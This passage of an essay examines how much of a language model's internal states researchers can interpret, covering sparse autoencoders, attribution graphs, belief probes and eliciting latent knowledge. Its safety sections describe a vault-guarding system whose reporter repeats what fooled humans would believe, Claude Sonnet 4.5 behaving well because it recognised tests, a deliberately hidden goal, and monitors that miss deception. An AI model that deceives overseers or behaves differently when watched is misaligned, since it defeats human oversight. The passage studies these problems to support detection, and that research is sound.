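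The argument assumes that the trainers reward the translator only for its answers. They could also alter the state the translator calls "diamond" and check whether the predictor's forecasts change as they should, which would expose the mapping to eggs. Or they could train the translator on labels from interpretability researchers who have examined the predictor's parts, though it would then learn those researchers' systematic mistakes.

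### Narrowing down the readings

Allowing only linear mappings would exclude the most far-fetched interpretations. This limit is reasonable because each unit works on a weighted sum of activations and can easily pick up information that lies along a direction. But it may lead researchers to miss information encoded in other ways. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite small networks, trained by Róbert Csordás and colleagues to repeat sequences, that store a symbol in the direction of an activation and the symbol's position in the activation's size. In 2025 they knew of no large pretrained language model that stored such a variable non-linearly. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) bases its definition of a representation on linear maps, but notes that a network and an algorithm can still have several alignments. The limit also doesn't exclude the misleading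 direction in the three-unit network or the turned Othello board.

A stricter test is whether a reading holds on new inputs. Sutter and colleagues' mappings failed on sentences with names that had not appeared in training. Geiger, Harding and Icard make this kind of failure central to their answer. They accept that a network implements every algorithm for which some mapping exists, but deny that every such algorithm explains what the network does. If a child compares pairs of shapes and faces by checking whether each pair matches, the same method should work when someone replaces the faces with arrows. A reading that fails on the arrows has at best described the child's behaviour in the original test. Researchers who use this test have to decide which new inputs matter, and they can never try them all. The test also cannot separate readings that agree on every input, as the two readings of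 TOM IS FURRY do.

In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis proposes preferring readings that assign natural properties, which mark real similarities between things. *Cat* is more natural than *partner of a cat in the swap*, and *H₂O* is more natural than *H₂O or XYZ*. This preference can decide between readings even where no experiment could, but it requires an account of which properties are natural. It could also give the wrong answer for a network that tracks a gerrymandered property. For example, Cappelen and Dever imagine a data-mining system that discovers a factor that looks thoroughly unnatural to us.

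Training history would rule out interpreting the Othello network's states as describing a rotated board, because the people who made the data used "C4" to mean the square C4. It could also show when a state first appeared and which examples shaped it. But researchers often lack the training records, and the same history can fit several interpretations. For example, training rewarded the network for predicting legal moves, and a state that tracks the board and a state that tracks the legal moves may both have helped it do that.

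Researchers could also accept several readings. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) describes an approach in which researchers use sparse autoencoder features to predict and control a model without claiming that the features are the model's real concepts. This is enough for many purposes, but researchers can't use it to find out whether a model believes what it says if two acceptable readings disagree about that.

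A compromise is to count as content only what all acceptable readings share. This works well for Tom and Bing, because the readings share every truth condition and we only have to give up saying which object each name refers to. In the XOR network, it could leave a hidden unit with no content if the unit means "or" on one reading and "and" on another. The number of uninterpreted states would then go up, even though every unit has a label on each reading.

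### Is the remaining choice arbitrary?

Stich charged that only custom favours our interpretation function over its rivals. Requiring interpretations to hold on new inputs is a good answer wherever the rivals make different predictions. Anyone who wants to know what a network will do next has a reason to reject the mappings that failed on new names, whatever their customs. Linearity supports this answer but cannot replace it, because it limits which patterns count as states without settling what those states are about.

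The answer doesn't apply to *H₂O or XYZ*, the reading behind TRUTH*. There is no XYZ on Earth, so nobody here will ever meet a case where the two readings of WATER differ. The state's history doesn't favour either reading, because every sample of H₂O that shaped the state was also a sample of *H₂O or XYZ*. Of the replies above, only the preference for natural properties favours the usual reading, and Stich could say that this preference is one more custom. He may be right about such cases, but they give us little reason to doubt the value of true beliefs, which is what he needs them to do. A person on Earth who adopted the rival reading would go on drinking the same water, and the change would never give them a belief that was true on one reading and false on the other.

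## How much of a language model is still uninterpreted?

For much of a language model, nobody has found even one reading of the states, let alone rival readings to argue over. Several published percentages relate to how much remains uninterpreted, but they are shares of different things: the variation in a model's activations, the features in an autoencoder, the prompts that researchers tried, or the cases in which a simplified copy of the model gives the same output. None is a share of belief-like states, which are the subject of Stich's claim.

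### Thirty-four million features and the London boroughs

The best-known figures are from 2024, when Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, described the features of Claude 3 Sonnet, including the one for the Golden Gate Bridge. They trained three sparse autoencoders on the model's middle layer, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. Each used fewer than 300 features per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, where

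share explained = 1 − (average squared error of the rebuilt activations) ÷ (average squared distance of the activations from their mean)

So the features failed to capture up to 35% of the variance. The share of variance missing can differ greatly from the share of information missing. Suppose an activation varies along two directions, with a standard deviation of 10 along one and 1 along the other. An autoencoder that captures only the first direction explains 100/101 of the variance, or 99%, but misses all the information in the second, which could be whether the model represents a statement as true. It is also possible that the missing 35% contains little that matters.

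Chalmers writes that just under half of the 34 million features seem interpretable, and notes that Claude itself did the interpreting. If he means half of all the features, this is hard to reconcile with the original study, in which 65% of the largest autoencoder's features never became active on a sample of ten million tokens. An inactive feature gives an interpreter no examples to work from, so at most about 12 million features, or 35%, could have received a label from that sample. His figure may describe only the active features. Templeton and colleagues found 100 randomly chosen features significantly more interpretable on average than 100 randomly chosen single units of the model, but that comparison doesn't measure what share of the features has a meaning.

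Their test on London is more informative because it starts from information the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet can list every London borough and name dozens of streets in many of them. To find a feature for a concept, the researchers took the five most active features at the end of a prompt about it and had Claude describe each one. A person then judged whether any description identified that concept. Even with the largest autoencoder, they found features for only about 60% of the boroughs.

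The concepts without features tended to be rare. Across chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept had about an even chance of having its own feature if it appeared roughly once in every N tokens of training text, where N is the number of active features. Researchers would therefore need around a billion active features to find one for something mentioned once in a billion tokens. Templeton and colleagues thought they were quite likely orders of magnitude short of finding every feature. Finding them all in every layer with their method would take much more computing power than training the model did.

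A model can have information about a concept without having a separate feature for it. For example, features for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together identify New York City. The total number of features also depends on the autoencoder. The smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, the next had two, and the largest had eleven. So the model has no fixed number of features, and researchers can't say what fraction of them they have found.

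### What autoencoders fail to rebuild

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the part of the activations that autoencoders miss. They used hundreds of autoencoders that other researchers had trained on the language models Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1, and split each activation x into three parts:

x = autoencoder's reconstruction + linear error + nonlinear error

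The linear error is the part of an autoencoder's error that a fixed linear rule can predict from x. If an autoencoder has not learned some features yet, such a rule should recover much of what is missing, because those features are directions in x. About half of the error was predictable this way, though the share ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders.

Larger autoencoders had less linear error. In the middle layers, nonlinear error stayed about the same across a wide range of sizes when the number of features active at once was fixed, though it fell somewhat in other layers. If this continues, researchers will never explain all of a middle layer just by building larger autoencoders of this kind. The larger autoencoders also did poorly on mostly the same passages as the smaller ones.

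The model uses the nonlinear part of the error, since restoring either part improved its predictions roughly in proportion to that part's size. It is less clear what the nonlinear part contains. New autoencoders trained on it left 59% of its variance unexplained, compared with 54% for the linear part, and their features were about five percentage points less interpretable. These differences are too small to show that the nonlinear part is meaningless.

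Some of the missing content may have a shape that autoencoders aren't designed to find. Engels and colleagues cite earlier evidence that language models represent some things, such as the days of the week, in a circle. A sparse list of separate directions is a clumsy description of a circle, just as the labels "black" and "white" were a clumsy description of the Othello network's board. A researcher who looked for circles might find such content quite easy to interpret.

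### Different runs find different features

The features an autoencoder learns depend partly on the random weights it starts from. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of autoencoders that differed only in their starting weights. They paired each feature in one with a feature in the other, and counted the two as shared if their directions were within about 46 degrees of each other (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). This is a fairly demanding standard, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly always close to perpendicular.

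Only 30% of features were shared between runs with 131,000 features on a layer of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for runs with about 33,000 features on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Even across nine runs on Pythia, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in no other. Some of these had clear meanings, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Any single run therefore misses some interpretable features, so the share of features with a label measures how much of that run's list has been interpreted, not how much of the model.

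Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, found more agreement between runs. They trained 96 autoencoders, with 16,384 features each, on one layer of GPT-2. On average, a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others, though most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The higher agreement is consistent with Paulo and Belrose's earlier finding that smaller autoencoders agree more.

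The unstable features seem to matter less. They were active less than half as often as the stable ones, so Gerasimov and colleagues compared the effect of removing stable features with that of removing four times as many unstable ones. Removing the stable features still damaged the model's predictions much more. Unstable features also tended to respond to superficial patterns in text. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of their automatically written descriptions, compared with 11.3% for stable features.

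The individual unstable features did not reappear, but most of the region of activation space they covered together did. Similarly, two surveyors can map the same field with grids laid at different angles, so that no grid lines match. The individual lines don't represent anything in the field. Some features that nobody can interpret may likewise be poor ways of dividing up a region that does carry information.

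### How accurate are the labels?

No person can check millions of feature descriptions by hand, so researchers usually have language models write and test them. One model reads passages that activate a feature and writes a description of it. Another uses the description to predict which new passages activate the feature. Paulo and Belrose tested descriptions on 100 passages that activated the feature and 100 that did not. The average score was 0.72 out of 1, where guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored below 0.62 and a quarter above 0.8, so about three quarters of the features would count as interpretable with a pass mark of 0.62, and about one quarter with a pass mark of 0.8.

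Descriptions also tend to fit a feature's strongest examples best. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues' measurements partly support this. They had Claude 3 Opus rate how well about a thousand activating passages fitted the label. Passages that strongly activated the feature were nearly all about the bridge, while those that activated it more weakly included some about other bridges and San Francisco landmarks. The researchers point out that strong activations affect the model's behaviour most. That is a good defence of the label for those cases, but it doesn't establish what the feature represents the rest of the time.

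A label can also be too narrow. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* mentions a feature for eyes that responds to the word for *eye* in several languages, to the colon in the smiley ":)", and to code that draws eyes. Someone who saw only the English examples might have labelled it "the word *eye*".

Labelling a single feature can take a lot of work. Templeton and colleagues found one that responded when a programmer had misspelt "right" as "rihgt" in Python code. It responded to the same mistake in two other programming languages but not in an ordinary English sentence, so it wasn't a general detector of misspellings. It also responded to division by zero and other errors, so "misspelling in code" was too narrow. When the researchers turned the feature up, Claude invented an error message for correct code. When they turned it down, Claude predicted the output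 that faulty code would have produced if it had been correct. The label "error in code" fits all these results, though the researchers suspect that the model has many other features for particular kinds of error.

These scores test only the information condition, which is easy to meet. Gerasimov and colleagues cite a 2025 finding that autoencoders can produce features with plausible descriptions even when the language model has random weights. Such a model has learned nothing, but its activations still vary with its input words, so some features will track those words.

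Other researchers train a language model to read activations and answer questions about them in English. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) tested such models on information that researchers had trained into another model but that did not appear in its input text. Their best versions matched or beat every other method tested on three of four tasks. But researchers can count mistakes only on questions they can already answer. On other questions, a fluent description could be wrong without anyone noticing.

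### Prompts and outputs explained

A researcher may understand how a model reached a particular answer without having labelled most of its features. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026) describes an experiment by Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a description of a patient who was 30 weeks pregnant and had severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache and nausea. They then had the model suggest another symptom to ask about. The attribution graph linked the patient's symptoms to features for preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, and linked those features to further signs of it. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's top suggestion changed to decreased appetite, a sign of the other candidate diagnosis.

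In 2025 Lindsey and colleagues reported that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they had tried. They chose those prompts themselves, so the share might be higher or lower for a random sample of what people ask Claude. They also acknowledged that even their successful examples captured only a small part of what the model was doing.

The replacement model behind such graphs often behaves differently from the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, the largest replacement model gave the same most likely next token as the original on 50% of prompts. This figure compares only outputs, so it can overstate or understate how similarly the two models work. They may agree on an easy word for different reasons, or disagree on a close choice despite working in much the same way.

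Researchers add *error nodes* to a graph to make it match the original model on a given prompt. These nodes stand for whatever the replacement features miss. *circuit-tracer*, a program for drawing such graphs, calculates the effect of each error node on the features and the output, as it does for each feature. A researcher can therefore see that an error node made a difference without knowing what, if anything, it represents. The graphs also take as given the model's *attention patterns*, which determine which earlier words the model draws on at each point. A graph can therefore show what the model did with a word without explaining why it attended to that word.

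Labelling the parts of a graph is slow, and *ADAG* (2026) describes a way to automate it. The method groups units that play similar roles, and a language model then writes one description of what activates each group and another of what the group promotes. One test case was the question "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" Earlier researchers had traced by hand how several models answered it, first recalling the state and then its capital. A comparison with human descriptions used only the best of the language model's 20 attempts, so the result doesn't show how reliable a single attempt would be.

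Researchers who test whole algorithms can instead report the share of inputs that an algorithm explains. Pîslar and colleagues did this in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, using versions of GPT-2 they had trained on two simple tasks. They combined several simple algorithms and matched each input with one that fitted it. The higher the accuracy they required when swapping states, the fewer inputs the combination explained. As with the scores for descriptions, the share depends on how good an explanation has to be.

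### Why none of these is a share of beliefs

Most labelled features stand for concepts, but a belief needs a whole proposition, which a model usually has to build from several concepts. Suppose researchers have labels for 60% of the concepts in a model, the same share as for the London boroughs, and that each proposition combines three concepts chosen independently. They would then have labels for all three concepts in about 22% of propositions (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6). The true share of propositions they could interpret might be higher, because common concepts are easier to find and appear in more propositions, or lower, because researchers would still have to work out how the concepts combine and whether the model believes the result.

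Some labelled features may not stand for concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet has one for sycophancy, which is active when the model flatters people. Chalmers points out that someone can be sycophantic without having the concept of sycophancy. The feature might correspond to how the model is behaving without representing anything, but it would still count as interpretable.

The figures also leave out any belief stored in the weights that the sampled text didn't activate, because they measure only activations on that text. Such a belief would be missing from both the interpreted and the uninterpreted share. Templeton and colleagues' sample, for example, didn't include any conversations in the format Claude uses with its users.

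Some probes seem to come closer to Stich's question because they allow for statements that are neither true nor false. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) trained probes with three classes (true, false and neither) on 16 open models. Their examples of "neither" were statements about invented things, such as made-up cities. They found that the models' activations carried a separate signal for these statements, which a two-class probe would have to label true or false.

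An invented city's name has no causal chain leading back to any city, so on Stich's account a state that stands for it may lack a truth condition. But the probe could be detecting only that the name was not in the model's training data. The model would probably represent a statement about a real village missing from that data the same way, even though the statement would be true or false. Conversely, GLIM NEAR is familiar, since the animal uses it all the time, but it has no truth condition under our intuitive interpretation function. A third class in a probe is useful for avoiding a forced answer, but it doesn't identify states without content.

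### Which gaps could researchers close?

Much of what remains uninterpreted is probably *unread*. Claude can describe the boroughs for which researchers found no feature, so we can already put the missing content into words. Larger autoencoders should find more of it, along with some of what is in the linear error. Researchers could find other unread states by looking for circles and other shapes. Attribution graphs can suggest what a feature means by showing its effects, and automatic descriptions also help if someone tests them by intervention.

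If a state's content is *inexpressible*, a larger autoencoder might isolate the state, but no description in existing words would capture its content. A good candidate would be a feature that reappears in every training run and clearly affects the output, even though no description predicts when it is active. Researchers could try to teach people the concept from examples, as they did with AlphaZero's chess concepts, or coin a word for it. The usual scores can't distinguish such a feature from one that is merely badly described, because both score poorly.

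No method can find the meaning of a state *without content*, and automatic descriptions may make such states harder to notice. A describer that studied GLIM for a few days might write "damp weather, hunger or owls" and score fairly well. The description would start to fail when the proportions changed, but only someone who tested it again later would notice. Error nodes and the nonlinear error might include states without content, but their effect on the output doesn't establish this, because unread and inexpressible states can also affect the output.

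Some uninterpreted features may not correspond to any state of the model. If a feature appears in only one of 96 training runs of an autoencoder, it may be a product of that run's random starting point. A researcher could then reduce the number of uninterpreted features by discarding it, without interpreting anything.

### One label, two mechanisms

Even a complete set of correct labels would leave out differences in how networks work. Suppose two networks both answer yes when asked whether Paris is in France or Peru. One has stored the answer to that question, while the other has stored only that Paris is in France and applies a general rule for "or". A log of their beliefs could list "Paris is in France or Peru" for both. But if someone changed the stored location of Paris to Spain, the second network would start to answer no, while the first would still answer yes.

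When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, some of its features compute the last digit of the sum, others estimate its size, and the model combines the two to get 95. When researchers suppressed the features for a number ending in 6, the model confidently answered 98. A network that had memorised a table of sums would also represent the answer as 95, but we would have no reason to expect it to make that mistake. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* argues that models commonly mix methods, and that a single model may use memorised text and shallow rules alongside more general methods.

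A label can also lead people to expect too much. Chalmers describes an experiment in which Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The edited model advised people who wanted to see the tower to fly to Rome, and it seemed to believe the tower was there. But when given "Rome has a tower called", it did not continue with "the Eiffel Tower". A person with that belief could normally also name the Eiffel Tower when asked about towers in Rome.

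Chalmers accepts that a description of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than a list of its beliefs and goals. He defends the list as one useful explanation among several, because people can understand it and it gives the system's reasons for acting. He also suggests adding to the log the reasons for each attitude and the mechanism responsible for it, so that the two networks that know about Paris would have different entries. This answers the objection, but it also means that labelling states is not enough, because researchers could know that a state means *the sum is 95* in every network they study and still not know how any of them adds.

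## Do the uninterpreted states matter for safety?

If researchers search a model's interpreted states for a dangerous goal and find none, the goal could still be among the states they haven't interpreted. How reassuring the search is depends on how likely it was to find the goal. Suppose the researchers think beforehand that there is a 10% chance that the model has such a goal, and that their labels would reveal it with probability c if it did. After they find nothing, the chance that the model has the goal is

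0.1 × (1 − c) ÷ (1 − 0.1 × c)

The chance falls to 1.1% if c is 0.9, but only to 4.3% if c is 0.6. None of the published coverage figures is an estimate of c, because a goal may be easier or harder to find than a London borough.

Labeling only concepts would make c low, because concept labels don't distinguish goals from beliefs. In an example from Chalmers, a system might believe that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, or have this as a goal.

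### The diamond in the vault

Developers might avoid the search by training the system to tell them what it knows. The earlier example of a translator rewarded for agreeing with its trainers about a diamond comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). The paper describes a hypothetical AI system that operates the machinery of a high-security vault. One part, the *predictor*, takes recent video from the vault's camera and a possible sequence of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system checks many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people. The video may look good because the actions stop a thief, or because they lead to a fake diamond on the pedestal or a camera that no longer shows the room.

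To predict the video correctly in the bad cases, the predictor has to take the tampering into account. Some of its internal states therefore seem to carry information that the video doesn't show. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training the system to report this information.

The obvious method is to add a *reporter*, which answers questions in English using the predictor's states, and to train it on situations simple enough for people to know the right answers. Christiano and colleagues suggest letting a weaker AI system run the vault for this purpose, so that any tampering is obvious. They then describe two reporters that would do equally well in training:

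- The *direct translator* converts the predictor's states into human terms. The predictor might store what is at every point in space, whereas a person thinks of the diamond as inside the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country. The direct translator finds the point where the diamond is and gives the matching human answer.
- The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video. It works out what a person who saw them would believe, and gives that as its answer.

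The two reporters disagree only when the tampering is good enough to fool people. The direct translator's answer is then that the diamond is gone, and the human simulator's is that it is safe. Training gives no reason to expect a direct translator rather than a human simulator. It even favours the human simulator if the people who label the training examples make mistakes, because the human simulator reproduces those mistakes.

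More cameras would help, but Christiano and colleagues don't want to rely on them, because a sufficiently clever plan might fool any set of sensors. It also seems dangerous to keep adding sensors to protect the diamond from the system that guards it. Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more, because the human simulator answers "yes" both when the diamond is safe and when it only looks safe. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the predictor's state as a source of random numbers to pick a situation that fits the video. Its answers vary a lot but are no better informed than the human simulator's.

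The direct translator is an interpretation function in Stich's sense, except that its builders have to find it by training. *ELK Thought Dump* treats ELK as a problem about meaning, and considers solving it by matching causes and effects. In a computer model of a hurricane, for example, changing the air pressure in one place affects the other variables roughly as it would in the real storm. An interpreter could similarly look for parts of the predictor whose causes and effects match those in people's understanding of the vault.

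This fails when a system reasons from effects to causes. Suppose the predictor infers from a broken window that a thief got in. Its state for the window causes its state for the thief, although in the world the thief broke the window. An interpreter who expected the two causal orders to match would swap the meanings of the two states. The information and use conditions don't have this problem, since the state for the thief can still correlate with thieves and guide the response to them.

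### Why rewarding true answers may not produce honest ones

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned the worry about the human simulator into a theorem. They represent the world as a set of variables that affect one another, only some of which the developers can observe. An answer to a question about a variable Y is *truthful* if it gives the actual value of Y. It is *honest* if it gives the value that the system itself considers most likely, so y is honest if

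P(Y = y | observations) ≥ P(Y = y′ | observations) for every value y′

where P stands for the system's own probabilities. Football referees who rely on linesmen with 99% accuracy are being honest when they repeat a linesman's mistake, but their decision isn't truthful.

Friedl and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a system's honest answers are exactly the truthful ones if the system is capable enough and its observations settle the value of Y. Rewarding truth might therefore produce honesty, but developers can only reward the answers that they, or whatever they use as an evaluator, judge to be true. For example, a system that an engineer trains to judge whether computer code is correct could learn to give either the correct judgement or the judgement the engineer would give.

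If the engineer makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every fully capable system will copy them, because doing so earns the most reward. If the engineer makes no mistakes, both kinds of system earn full reward and differ only later, when they meet code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. So training that depends only on feedback about behaviour cannot guarantee an honest system, even if all the feedback is correct.

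The theorem has several assumptions:

- The training method has no preference between systems that do equally well in training.
- The evaluator would make a mistake in at least one situation outside training.
- The system and the developers divide the world into the same variables, and each question refers unambiguously to one of them.
- The system is not mistaken about what it observes.

The result about an engineer who makes mistakes during training also requires that the system's answers affect nothing except its own reward.

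The theorem depends mainly on its first assumption. It shows only that training may produce a system that copies the evaluator, and it doesn't estimate how often this would happen. Real training methods probably favour some equally successful systems over others, but Christiano and colleagues found it far from obvious which reporter they would favour. The theorem covers only methods that depend on behaviour alone, so it doesn't rule out a method that also examines internal states. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability to provide feedback, which is a good reason to interpret the states that bear on a system's answers.

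### Beliefs that nobody can ask about

In Friedl and colleagues' definition, a question is the name of a variable and its answer is the variable's value, so we can't ask for a belief about something we haven't named. This limit affects different kinds of uninterpreted state in different ways.

An honest system could report the content of an *unread* state, because people can ask whether someone tampered with the camera without knowing where the system stores that information. But if the content is *inexpressible*, the system could answer every question honestly and still leave it out. The data-mining system that finds an unnamed factor behind early deaths might have a belief like this. If a state is *without content*, there is no variable to ask about, even though the state may affect what the system does.

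Friedl and colleagues also acknowledge the opposite problem. People may ask about a variable that corresponds to nothing in the system's model of the world, and it isn't clear what an honest answer would be. They leave such mismatches for later work.

The same difficulty arises when people want to give a system a goal. Cappelen and Dever consider a version of Isaac Asimov's First Law of Robotics, which forbids an AI system from injuring a human being or letting one come to harm through inaction. Developers can give a system exactly this law only if it has the concepts of injury and harm. If the system's contents are alien, Cappelen and Dever suggest looking for one of its own concepts that is suitably related to harm. They would check whether facts about human flourishing help determine what the concept means, and compare its role in the system with the role that the difference between a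 good life and a bad one has for us.

This may be the best developers could do, but the substitute could match our concept in every case they checked and still differ in others. Suppose the system counts people as harmed only if they would complain. That concept would agree with ours about most injuries, but a system that followed it could drug everyone into contentment. The developers would be in the same position as the engineer who graded all the training examples correctly.

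### Steering without full understanding

Some researchers think that safety doesn't require anything close to a complete interpretation. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why the company's mechanistic interpretability team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses problems that matter for safety and judges its methods by whether they help with a measurable task.

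Its main example is a test of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On Anthropic's existing tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because it had become much better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took two prompts, one suggesting a test and the other a conversation with a real user, and recorded the activations for each. They then subtracted the difference from the model's activations during the tests:

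x′ = x − α(h₁ − h₂)

Here h₁ comes from the test prompt, h₂ from the other prompt, and α sets the strength of the change. With this change, the model behaved badly in about 8% of cases.

Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, added that the long effort to understand networks almost completely had been no use here. Sparse autoencoders did no better than the difference between two prompts. Google DeepMind also doubts that such understanding is close. Networks spread features across layers, and they often compensate when researchers disable a part, so the results of interventions are hard to interpret. Models now also work through long series of steps with outside tools, so there is much more to explain than a single answer.

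The example shows that a partial interpretation can be enough, but the researchers did need some interpretation. They chose the two prompts for their meaning and took the difference between them to represent the model's recognition of a test. Google DeepMind acknowledges that it is hard to verify that such a change removes this recognition without side effects. If the subtraction also disturbed other states, it might have caused some of the bad behaviour itself. To rule that out, researchers would have to know what else the subtraction affects, including states they haven't interpreted.

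The team still found sparse autoencoders useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for, such as a goal that other researchers had deliberately hidden in a model. When researchers already know what they are looking for, simpler methods usually work better. This division makes sense, but uninterpreted states still matter to the pragmatic approach, because researchers can't aim a simple method at a danger nobody has thought of.

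In the comments on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, one reader objected that the most important discoveries rarely come from planning for impact, since Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted the uses of their theories. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements, and that these could reduce the risk substantially. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a later critique, grants that slow work on understanding networks is hard to defend when safety seems urgent, but rejects the change of direction. Google DeepMind itself warns that a good score can mislead. For example, a lie detector that reacts only to explicit admissions such as "I should lie now" could score perfectly on a test and miss real deception.

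Wiblin summarised Nanda's view in 2025 as the hope that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would help, provided that other safety techniques filled the gaps. Suppose a harmful plan involves three concepts, and researchers have an independent 90% chance of reading each one. They would read at least one of them 99.9% of the time, but all three only 73% of the time. Partial coverage is therefore much better for raising suspicion than for working out the plan. The chances would be worse if the concepts all came from a subject that researchers had barely studied, because they would tend to miss all three together.

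### When an unread state changes a decision

A small example shows what researchers need to know about a state they can't read. Suppose a bank's model approves a payment when

a + r ≥ 0

Researchers have interpreted a, which measures how well the payment fits the customer's habits, but not r. If a = 2, the model approves the payment unless r falls below −2, so r matters to this decision only if it can fall that low, however much it varies above −2.

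Suppose a is spread evenly between −3 and 3, so its variance is 3, and r varies independently of a. The table compares two possibilities for r.

| Values of r | r's share of the variance of a + r | Can r change the decision when a = 2? |
|---|---|---|
| spread evenly from −2 to 10 | 80% | no |
| −3 for one payment in a thousand, otherwise 0 | 0.3% | yes |

In the first row, most of the variation is uninterpreted, but researchers can predict the decision from a alone whenever a is 2 or more. In the second, they have interpreted nearly all the variation but will still occasionally mispredict the decision. Likewise, the amount of variance that an autoencoder leaves unexplained does not measure how often researchers will mispredict a decision.

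So researchers need a lower limit for r more than they need its meaning. They could try to estimate one by measuring r on randomly chosen payments. If r never falls below −2 in 10,000 of them, researchers can be 95% confident that it falls below −2 in fewer than about 3 in 10,000 payments overall. That still allows up to 300 cases in a million payments. The estimate also assumes that future payments will resemble the ones tested, and a fraudster may deliberately make payments that differ.

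Engineers could instead set a limit by raising r to −2 whenever it falls lower. The model would then approve every payment for which a is at least 2. But r might be low because the model has detected a stolen card, in which case the change would remove a useful safeguard. The engineers can work out how to control r from the arithmetic alone, but to decide whether they should, they would have to find out what the payments with low r have in common. This is how people usually start to interpret a state.

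A system could also alert people to unusual cases without translating its states. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the diamond example and aims to distinguish predictions that the diamond will stay in the vault from predictions that it will only appear to, by looking for something abnormal in how a prediction is produced. For the bank, this could mean having a person review payments with an unusually low r. The approach would work best if harmful cases were rare and their mechanism unusual, since people can't inspect every odd but harmless payment.

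### Do plans against people need concepts that people share?

Even a system with many alien concepts might need familiar ones to harm us. To deceive the owner of the diamond, it would have to take into account what the owner can see. Christiano and colleagues point out that the facts people need in such a case are fairly simple. People understand what it means for a camera not to show what is happening in a room. If an honest reporter said the video was wrong, they could reject the plan without knowing how the tampering worked or anything else about the system's internal states.

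This argument is strong when applied to deliberate deception. Whether deception succeeds depends on facts about the people deceived, so a system that is good at it must carry information about those facts somewhere, though perhaps not in any single state. The same reasoning applied to the prize behind the doors.

However, finding familiar concepts in a system is only a weak warning sign. A system that schedules nurses also represents people, including where they will be and what they will notice. To tell whether a system plans to avoid people's attention or only predicts it, researchers would again need propositions and attitudes.

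The argument is also weaker for harm that is a side effect. A system managing an economy in pursuit of a goal that no human concept matches could ruin a town without representing the town's ruin. People can still ask about the outcome in their own terms, such as whether everyone in the town will have enough to eat. Similarly, people in 1890, before the discovery of radioactivity, could have asked whether miners would fall ill, even though they could not have asked whether a mineral was radioactive.

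Asking the system about outcomes is probably the best response to the worry about inexpressible states, because people can usually describe a disaster even if they can't describe its cause. But the system may not have tracked the outcome they ask about, and they may not think to ask until it is too late. Also, if the system can't be trusted to answer honestly, someone has to work out from its internal states whether it represents the miners as safe.

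### How well belief probes carry over to new cases

Probes that separate true statements from false ones do something close to this. But a useful probe has to work on cases unlike its training examples, since people don't need a probe when they already know the answer.

The early results were discouraging. In the tests on negated statements described earlier, the probes in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (Levinstein and Herrmann, 2023) classified 81–83% of ordinary scientific statements correctly, but only 37–41% of negated ones. Adding the ordinary scientific statements and negated statements about companies to the training set raised accuracy on the negated scientific statements to only 53–60%.

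Levinstein and Herrmann also tested a method that needs no labels, which Collin Burns and colleagues had proposed in 2022. It gives the probe a statement and its negation, and trains it to minimise

(1 − p₁ − p₂)² + min(p₁, p₂)²

p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two sentences. The first term is small if they add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The second is small if at least one of them is close to 0, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to every sentence. In Levinstein and Herrmann's tests, the probes met both requirements but were right only 50–57% of the time, about as good as guessing. In two of the three layers they tested, the probes had mostly learned to recognise negation. They gave nearly every plain sentence a probability close to 1 and nearly every negated one a probability close to 0, whether or not the sentence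 was true.

A wider choice of examples wouldn't rule out everything other than truth that a probe might be detecting, such as whether scientists accept a statement. To tell the two apart, researchers would need true statements that scientists don't accept, and those are the hardest to label with confidence. Probes trained on human labels therefore have a weakness similar to that of reporters trained on human answers.

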